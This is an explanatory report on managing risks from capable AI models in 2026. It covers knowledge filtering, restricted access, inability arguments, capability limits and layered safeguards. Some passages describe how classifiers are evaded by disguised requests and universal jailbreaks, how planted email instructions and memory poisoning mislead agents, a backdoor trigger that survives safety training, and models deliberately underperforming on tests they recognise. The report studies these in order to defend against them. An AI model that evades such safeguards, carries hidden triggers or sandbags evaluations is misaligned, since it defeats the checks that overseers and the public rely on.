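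A developer also cannot guarantee slow recovery by showing that the information is gone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model contains no information about a dataset, yet one step of fine-tuning is enough to recover it. A guarantee would also have to cover how the model changes during the attack. For now, developers can only measure how much retraining particular attacks need, and a better attack may need less.

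### Which abilities can be separated

Deep Ignorance succeeded with biological knowledge, but earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had not reliably produced safer models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. A precise scientific fact comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. But a model can be rude or attempt a harmful request without such precise knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the effects of filtering seem to last when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a niche topic.

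Hacking knowledge is harder to isolate than specialised biology because it draws on general programming skill. To find a use-after-free error, a model has to understand how programs manage memory. Ordinary programming textbooks teach this, and a programmer needs the same understanding to fix the error. A filter that removed all this material would make the model much worse at writing software.

The evidence on removing hacking knowledge is mixed. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports that unlearning with an existing set of cybersecurity texts caused a large drop in general ability. By contrast, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a method that greatly reduced scores on questions about offensive security with little effect on general knowledge or harmless computing questions. GRAM's cybersecurity module could also be removed with little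 effect on other abilities. But the last two results come from tests of answering questions and predicting the text of research papers, and a model could do badly at both and still find a flaw by reading a program's code. Developers of models with strong hacking ability have instead limited who may use them.

Roland et al. and Anthropic both accept that some harmful abilities may overlap so much with useful ones that no method can separate them. Methods that do work can also remove harmless subjects. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same filters could suppress historical events or political viewpoints. This is a good reason for developers to publish what they filter, at least in general terms.

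### Looking up or working out what is missing

A model can use dangerous information that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and gave the models each question with its summary. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented them from using the summaries to answer, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the summaries.

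A developer who runs the model can respond by restricting its authority, for example by blocking web searches on dangerous subjects. But someone with their own copy of the weights can connect the model to any search tool or paste in a paper. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information this way gains little from the model. That seems right for a simple fact, but less so for a technical paper the person could not understand without help.

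A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. Scientists developed dangerous techniques from more general knowledge, and a model with that knowledge might be able to repeat some of their reasoning. It could not easily deduce a result that depends on an experiment, such as which mutations appeared in a particular virus. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless training data.

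Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better on larger models, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A much larger model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few that it finds with a search tool. They still expect filtering to help, because a model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason at length in writing, which would give a monitoring system more chances to catch it. Developers can monitor this reasoning only in copies of the model that they run themselves.

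## Limiting who may use the strongest models and how capable they become

Developers cannot easily remove a model's ability to hack without damaging its ability to program. They can instead restrict who may use its hacking ability, as long as nobody else has the weights. During 2026, AI companies restricted access to several of their strongest models. By the end of the year, their leaders were also proposing limits on how capable models should become.

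### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software before attackers had a comparable tool. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including at least one in every major operating system and web browser. Willison thought the restriction was necessary. Mozilla used its early access to fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150.

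In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos' ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This supports the case for restriction, because defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, while attackers have much more use for a working exploit.

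The full restriction lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently considered such a model too disruptive for any existing safeguards. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 at the same time, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two models as identical apart from the limits on what Fable 5's users can do.

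Those limits depend on classifiers that check every request. According to an Anthropic help page, requests for exploits, malware or attack tools go to a weaker Opus model, and the user can see when this happens. The same applies to many biology questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses, for example in virology. People doing routine security work can use Fable 5, but many of their requests will probably go to the weaker model.

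Sending a request to a weaker model is milder than refusing it. A user whose harmless question sets off the classifier usually still gets an answer, so Anthropic can make the classifier cautious. But if the classifier misses a harmful request, the user gets help from a Mythos-class model. In April, only people with approved accounts could use such a model, a restriction that ordinary code can enforce. In June, Anthropic replaced that deterministic safeguard for the public with a probabilistic one, the classifier.

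At first, Anthropic also hid some of the limits. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes its explanation that Fable 5 would be less effective at some work on developing advanced AI, such as designing specialised chips, and that users would not see when this happened. Researchers objected that hidden limits could distort their evaluations. Within two days Anthropic had apologised and promised to make its hidden safeguards visible, as WinBuzzer (2026) reports. (WinBuzzer describes the affected requests as suspected distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers. The text that Interconnects quotes, however, lists distillation among the cases where users would see the safeguard.)

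Visible limits let an attacker learn which requests the classifier caught and reword them. Hidden limits still seem worse overall, because an honest user cannot tell whether a poor answer is due to the model's ability or a deliberate restriction.

Even visible safeguards made Fable 5 hard to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent organisations could not evaluate the model fully because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, so some evaluators withheld their private test questions. A restriction meant to keep attackers away from an ability can therefore also stop outsiders from measuring it, unless the developer gives evaluators separate access.

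### Choosing whom to trust

In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned to release the model broadly but to limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Anthropic had instead withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, including for uses unrelated to hacking.

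Dividing access by subject burdens ordinary users much less. Someone who wants help with a novel does not need vetting, and a security researcher can apply for more access. But the developer has to recognise which requests belong to the restricted subject. This is hard when a request to find a memory error could come from the program's author or from someone planning to attack it.

Vetting users avoids some of that difficulty because access depends on who the person is instead of what the request means. Ordinary code can then check whether an account belongs to the trusted group, but it cannot detect that the account has been stolen or that an approved employee has become dishonest.

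A small group of trusted users is easier to watch, but limiting access to them leaves out many defenders. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, warned in August that hospitals and water treatment plants would face more attacks as AI made hacking cheaper. They said organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A small hospital is unlikely to have a security team that could pass a developer's vetting and make good use of the model. It will probably benefit only if its software suppliers have access and it installs their fixes promptly.

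### Withholding a discovery

Developers may also need to restrict access to what a model has already found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks on cryptography that the company's researchers discovered with Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to keep them secret.

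Anthropic and OpenAI announced more sensitive findings on 5 December. They reported in a joint statement that each company's researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards that the US government wants organisations to adopt, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

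The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They are adding safeguards so that their models, including those used only inside the companies, will not help anyone devise new attacks on common cryptographic systems.

Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted the companies to go further. According to a summary of that report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency asked them to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA. The joint statement argues that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and it does not announce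 a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only if it withstands rigorous attempts to break it. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not prevent adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in wider use of cryptography.

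The argument is persuasive about the long term, because two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could as well. But a delay can help if defenders use it. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If secrecy lasts until then, it will protect those systems from attacks that rely on the findings, but it cannot protect messages that someone intercepts now and stores to decrypt later.

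A discovery is also harder to keep secret than a model. A person who learns the main idea of an attack can pass it on in conversation, and the companies cannot revoke that knowledge as they can revoke an account.

### Arguing that a model could not cause the harm

Before any of these measures become necessary, a developer may be able to argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe where people intend to use it. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer can combine in one:

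- Inability: the system could not cause the catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: outside measures would prevent it from doing so.
- Trustworthiness: the system would behave well even though it could cause the harm.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

To make an inability argument, a developer names a harm, works out which abilities a model would need to cause it, and tests whether the model has them. If the model lacks a necessary ability by a wide margin, the developer does not have to show that its classifiers work or that its users are honest. The model's aims don't matter either, because even a badly misaligned model couldn't cause the harm without that ability.

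The developer needs an upper limit on the model's ability, but a test directly establishes only a lower one. If the model fails, this shows only that the testers did not get it to succeed. Someone else might succeed with better instructions, better tools or a little fine-tuning, and a model that recognised the test might deliberately do badly.

The margin can also disappear quickly. Suppose that an attack has ten steps, that the model completes each with probability p, and that one failure ends the attempt. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is:

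p¹⁰

At p = 0.5, the attack succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At p = 0.8 it succeeds 11% of the time, and at p = 0.95 it succeeds 60% of the time. If testers ran the whole attack 100 times on the model with p = 0.5, they would have a 91% chance of seeing no success, and might conclude that the model was far from dangerous. Testing each step separately would give them an earlier warning.

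In a review published in October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

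METR's conclusion therefore may not apply to a more capable model, even one with the same training methods and safeguards. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that help models do AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Both trends weaken inability arguments, since the model may be closer to being able to cause harm and the developer less able to tell how close.

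In cybersecurity, developers already seem unable to argue that some models are too weak to help a serious attacker. After OpenAI said that Astra had reached a critical threshold, it had to rely on safeguards and on limiting who could use the model's strongest abilities.

### Agreeing on a limit

Developers could keep inability arguments valid for longer by agreeing not to build models above a certain level of capability. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people need such limits to stay in control of their future, though they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

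The limits would rise over time. Developers could pass each threshold once they had shown sufficient safeguards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a threshold could delay a developer that lacked good safeguards. But the delay would depend on who decided whether the safeguards were sufficient, and a company that judged its own could raise the limit whenever it wanted.

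A limit also needs a measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text of N tokens, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction. The expression in brackets is called the loss, and researchers use either measure. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree to limits on their models, including a minimum perplexity, until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

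Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and before the reinforcement learning that rewards it for solving problems and following instructions. One advantage of perplexity is that it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who for this reason prefers a limit based on perplexity to one based on computing power alone, as much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

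On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in response. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises these drawbacks.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

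Developers could also raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Suppose a word accounts for 1% of a text, and a developer trains the model to give it a millionth of its usual probability. The loss rises by about 0.01 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.14, which raises the perplexity by roughly 15%, although the model has lost the use of only one word. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity because it gives some tokens a probability of zero. They think auditors would notice such an obvious trick but might miss a subtler one.

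Kaplan's final objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of environments in this kind of training, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

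Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how fast models would still improve under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if companies that could no longer improve pretraining put all their effort into the later stages of training.

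Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, which could slow development and be improved later. They are more worried that researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them in the largest models, so that models' capabilities could jump quickly if a company abandoned the limit or someone stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well.

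Anthropic has limited its own development through short delays, which it can impose without waiting for its competitors to agree. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

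### How long a restriction lasts

If one company restricts an ability, others may still develop it, and using it becomes cheaper. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a task costs $10,000 today, its cost after t years is:

$10,000 / 13ᵗ

The cost is then about $770 after one year and $59 after two, halving roughly every three months. An attacker who can spend only $1,000 would have to wait about 11 months, and one who can spend only $100 would have to wait 21 or 22 months.

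These dates are only a rough guide because the rate is an average, and particular tasks can become cheaper much faster. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. At that rate, the $10,000 task would cost no more than about $120 after one year.

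A benchmark score is also an imperfect measure of the ability to cause harm. A cheap model might match an expensive one on science questions but be much worse at a long attack on a real network, where it has to recover from mistakes. A small model trained specifically to hack could be better at such an attack than its score on science questions suggests.

More importantly, the formula gives the cost of using an ability that some available model already has. It does not predict when a second developer will build such a model, or whether that developer will let attackers use it. The restriction could end suddenly if someone stole the weights. Someone might also reproduce part of the ability by distillation, which Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 are meant to detect.

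Recent events give a better idea of the delay. OpenAI said Astra had reached its critical threshold less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The companies use different thresholds, so this does not show that the two models are equally good at hacking, but the interval is reasonably close to Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend. Government agencies expected a similarly short interval. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of AI-enabled attacks on advanced systems in a joint statement that said "The timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

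Open-weight models matter most because people can use them without anyone's permission. In December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were some months behind the best closed models in general ability. The lag may be longer for an ability that their developers do not pursue or that they filter out of the training data. But once someone publishes weights with the restricted ability, restricting other models no longer keeps people from getting it.

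A developer who restricts an ability should plan for the restriction to last months and judge it by how much defenders can fix in that time. A browser maker that updates its users' software automatically can fix a great deal, but a water company whose control system needs a year of testing before any change may still be vulnerable when the restriction ends.

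## Adding further safeguards and estimating their combined strength

When a restriction ends, or when any restriction would make the system useless, protection depends on other safeguards. Any of these can fail, so designers usually combine several. They then need to estimate how often all the safeguards will fail at once, but the most common calculation often gives a figure that is far too low.

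### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason compared protections against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that protection fails, and an accident normally happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, report that AI safety researchers increasingly think this way instead of looking for a single dependable technique. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the interim International AI Safety Report, prepared for a 2024 summit in Seoul, also highlighted the model.

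Suppose that the office assistant has two safeguards against planted instructions, its training and a classifier that screens incoming email, and that each misses 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the other. The share that gets past both is then:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

In a more extreme example from Dung and Mai, ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times. If the ten always failed in the same conditions, they would fail together 10% of the time, and a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would be better than all ten combined.

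Real safeguards usually fall somewhere between these extremes, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose that 4% of attacks are unusually well disguised:

| Attacks | Share of all attacks | Chance of passing each layer | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well disguised | 4% | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary | 96% | 0.01875 | 0.00035 |

Each layer still misses 5% of all attacks:

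0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.01875 = 0.05

But the share that passes both layers is about ten times the earlier figure:

0.04 × 0.8² + 0.96 × 0.01875² ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%

A third layer with the same weaknesses would reduce the combined miss rate only to about 2%. Replacing the second layer instead with a cruder one that misses 20% of attacks but fails independently of the first would reduce it to 1% (0.05 × 0.2). A safeguard's own miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it adds. If a designer knows only that two layers each miss 5% of attacks, their combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%.

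An attacker can also try more than once. With a 0.25% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.0025)^1000 ≈ 0.92

At 2.6% per attempt, the attacker reaches about the same probability after only 100 attempts. An attacker who sent the same email repeatedly would probably do worse, because it would tend to fail for the same reason each time, but one who learned from each failure could do much better. Once attackers know how to produce the well-disguised kind of email, 64% of their attempts get past both layers.

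### Evidence that safeguards fail together

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which separately written versions of a program outvote a faulty one. Engineers hoped that different people would make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

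Every program gave the right answer more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults involved students from both universities. Some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. One program failed 37 times because of this, and each time another program failed too. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others made.

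The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that other applications might give different results. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by assuming independence, not that it was useless. Some proponents of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

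According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea has become popular again because language models make extra versions cheap to write. If one model writes all the versions, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in AI safety methods. They checked seven ways of training or designing a safe model against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. Three of the methods need few extra resources and fit current practice: training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and two are also vulnerable to a sixth.

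Other combinations looked better. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is pretending. Representation engineering changes the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only weakness these two methods share is that a model may apply its safety training in dangerous ways to new situations. However, nobody has shown that debate works in practice for the most capable models.

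Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They rely on argument rather than experiments, and they record only whether a condition could defeat a method, not how likely that is. Two methods with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions, so the analysis is more useful as a warning against multiplying failure rates than as an estimate of the risk. They also leave out monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently.

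### Adding a safeguard that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Regulators instead required it to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it had to act. The backup uses simple wired circuits and might contain no design faults.

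Littlewood and Rushby call the two systems channels. Their argument has three steps:

1. A perfect backup never fails, so the whole system can fail only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does.
3. The backup is either perfect or imperfect on every demand alike. Knowing which it is says nothing about whether the main channel will fail on a particular, randomly selected demand.

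The probability that the whole system fails on a demand is therefore at most:

P(main channel fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

If the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 5% chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000.

The same reasoning does not work for two ordinary channels. One channel's failure suggests that the demand was difficult, which makes the other more likely to fail too. Their combined failure rate is the product of their individual rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both. In the example with well-disguised attacks, the product is 0.25% and the covariance is about 2.3%, so ignoring the covariance leaves out most of the risk.

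The result depends on several assumptions. "Perfect" means that the backup never has a critical failure. A proof that it meets its specification doesn't establish this, because the specification may be wrong. The two channels may also share a flaw, such as relying on the same sensor or on the same mistaken idea of what counts as dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for this, and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value. That raises the limit in the example to about 6 in 100,000.

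Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. For example, seeing the main channel fail may make an assessor doubt that the engineers understood the requirements for either channel. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, continues work on this problem. One earlier solution is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Under this rule, an assessor who is 95% confident in the figure for the main channel and 90% confident in the figure for the backup can be at least 85% confident in the product of the two figures.

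The result also assumes that demands arrive at random, whereas an attacker chooses them. Suppose the main channel is the office assistant's model, which usually refuses planted instructions, and the backup is the gate that allows email only to the manager. If an attacker finds an instruction that always works on the model, the model's failure rate of one in 1,000 no longer applies, and the limit rises to 5%, the probability that the gate has a flaw. If the gate does have a flaw and the attacker finds it, every later attack can succeed.

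Even so, this is much better than relying on two probabilistic safeguards. More attempts don't help an attacker against a perfect gate, so the chance of any success stays at or below 5% over 1,000 attempts or a million, apart from flaws that bypass the gate. Two independent safeguards with a combined miss rate of 0.25% have a 92% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. The engineer can reduce the risk further, for example by proving the gate's code correct and checking that no other route to the mail server exists.

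### Training and classifiers

A simple gate cannot block some harms, because the danger lies in what a text means. Developers mostly use training and classifiers against these harms.

Training takes fewer resources to run than any other layer because it is part of the model itself, and most attacks on current models fail against it. But Dung and Mai quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". They also describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Several standard kinds of safety training, used together, failed to remove it. The methods may have failed because they all reward good behaviour in training, where the trigger seldom appears.

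A classifier is a separate check on the model's input or output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for input and one for output. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of what to allow and what to block. They were designed to stop universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work for most dangerous questions in a field. The system needed 23% more computing than the model alone and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

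*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers could get past both the input and output classifiers by disguising their requests and the model's answers. The output classifier evaluated the answer without the request, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in context. Anthropic's researchers therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that evaluates the request and answer together.

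They paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious vulnerability was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five:

| System | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
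| Cheap exchange classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The exchange classifier seems to have halved the rate of vulnerabilities, although two vulnerabilities are too few for a precise comparison. It also cost about 50% more to run than the original pair. In the two-stage version, a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% to the stronger one, which contributed to a fivefold reduction in cost.

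The final version adds a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and an ordinary classifier detect different things, so the two together can be stronger than either alone. This version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

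That is strong evidence that attacks have become harder, but the test was for a method that got every question answered, and a criminal may need only one answer. Expert attackers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic also built its classifiers from smaller Claude models, so the classifiers might misread some of the same texts as the Claude model they protect.

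Attackers who disguise a request to get it past a classifier may get worse answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Other disguises may reduce accuracy less, so this effect is a useful but unreliable obstacle.

Developers also have to adjust a classifier after release. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier for a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure covers one known technique, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block a new one.

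A month later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Virology and toxicology remained blocked. If most of the removed blocks were false alarms, the change helped users a great deal with little loss of security, but outsiders cannot tell from the percentage alone whether they were.

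### Monitoring, human approval and recovery

Monitoring means checking an agent's activity, during or after its work, for signs that something has gone wrong. It can reveal a pattern that no single request shows, such as an assistant opening hundreds of old messages to write a short summary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews activity later from measures that can block an action. The difference matters because a later review cannot stop a leak that takes less than a second.

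Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance by security specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. They recommend recording an agent's normal behaviour for at least 30 days before tuning the rules that detect unusual behaviour, so an agent may run for a month before monitoring works well. They also recommend "circuit breakers", which suspend an agent without human confirmation if it crosses a set threshold.

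Some attacks develop too slowly to be caught by a monitor that checks one session at a time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that build up across sessions. Chu alone classified the 116 papers, so the survey's exact counts are uncertain. A designer can avoid much of the risk from these slow attacks by giving an agent long-term memory only if it needs it.

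Human approval adds a different kind of judgement. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. The brief also describes the risk of approval fatigue, in which people ignore requests or click through them, creating an "illusion of oversight".

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% refused the dangerous command. If an earlier safeguard misses 5% of attacks and reviewers independently stop 13.6% of those, 4.3% still get through. The true figure could be higher, because a message plausible enough to fool the model may also fool the reviewer.

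Approval is probably more effective when requests are rare, which is one reason to use policy checks, such as Prudentia's, that reduce the number of requests. Each request should show the email's actual recipient and full text, taken directly from the tool call. If the reviewer sees only the model's description and the model has been misled, that description can mislead the reviewer too.

Recovery limits the damage once the other safeguards have failed. The guidance from Amazon and SANS recommends keeping backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent cannot access with its credentials. When something goes wrong, software should simultaneously revoke the agent's credentials, block its outgoing connections, disable its tools and restrict its data. A company can then restore a deleted mailbox and replace a stolen password, but it cannot undo the leak of a client's diagnosis, so preventing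 leaks deserves more effort than preventing deletions.

### A layered design for the office assistant

Suppose that Ana again wants the assistant to summarise her email about Project X and send the summary to Maya, her manager. The company can use deterministic limits for the worst harms and rely on probabilistic safeguards for those that no simple rule can define:

| Harm | Deterministic limit | Further safeguards | Remaining risk |
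|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider receives private email | Email only to Maya, in plain text; no web access or remote images | Alarm if the assistant tries any other address | A flaw in the gate, or automatic forwarding from Maya's account |
| The assistant deletes or alters records | Read-only access to the mailbox and files | Backups outside its reach | A flaw in the access controls |
| Maya receives someone's salary details | Access only to Project X records | Classifier that looks for personal data | A record filed under the wrong project |
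| Maya receives a false progress figure | None | Training, a classifier, and a link from each figure to its source | A convincing lie that nobody checks |
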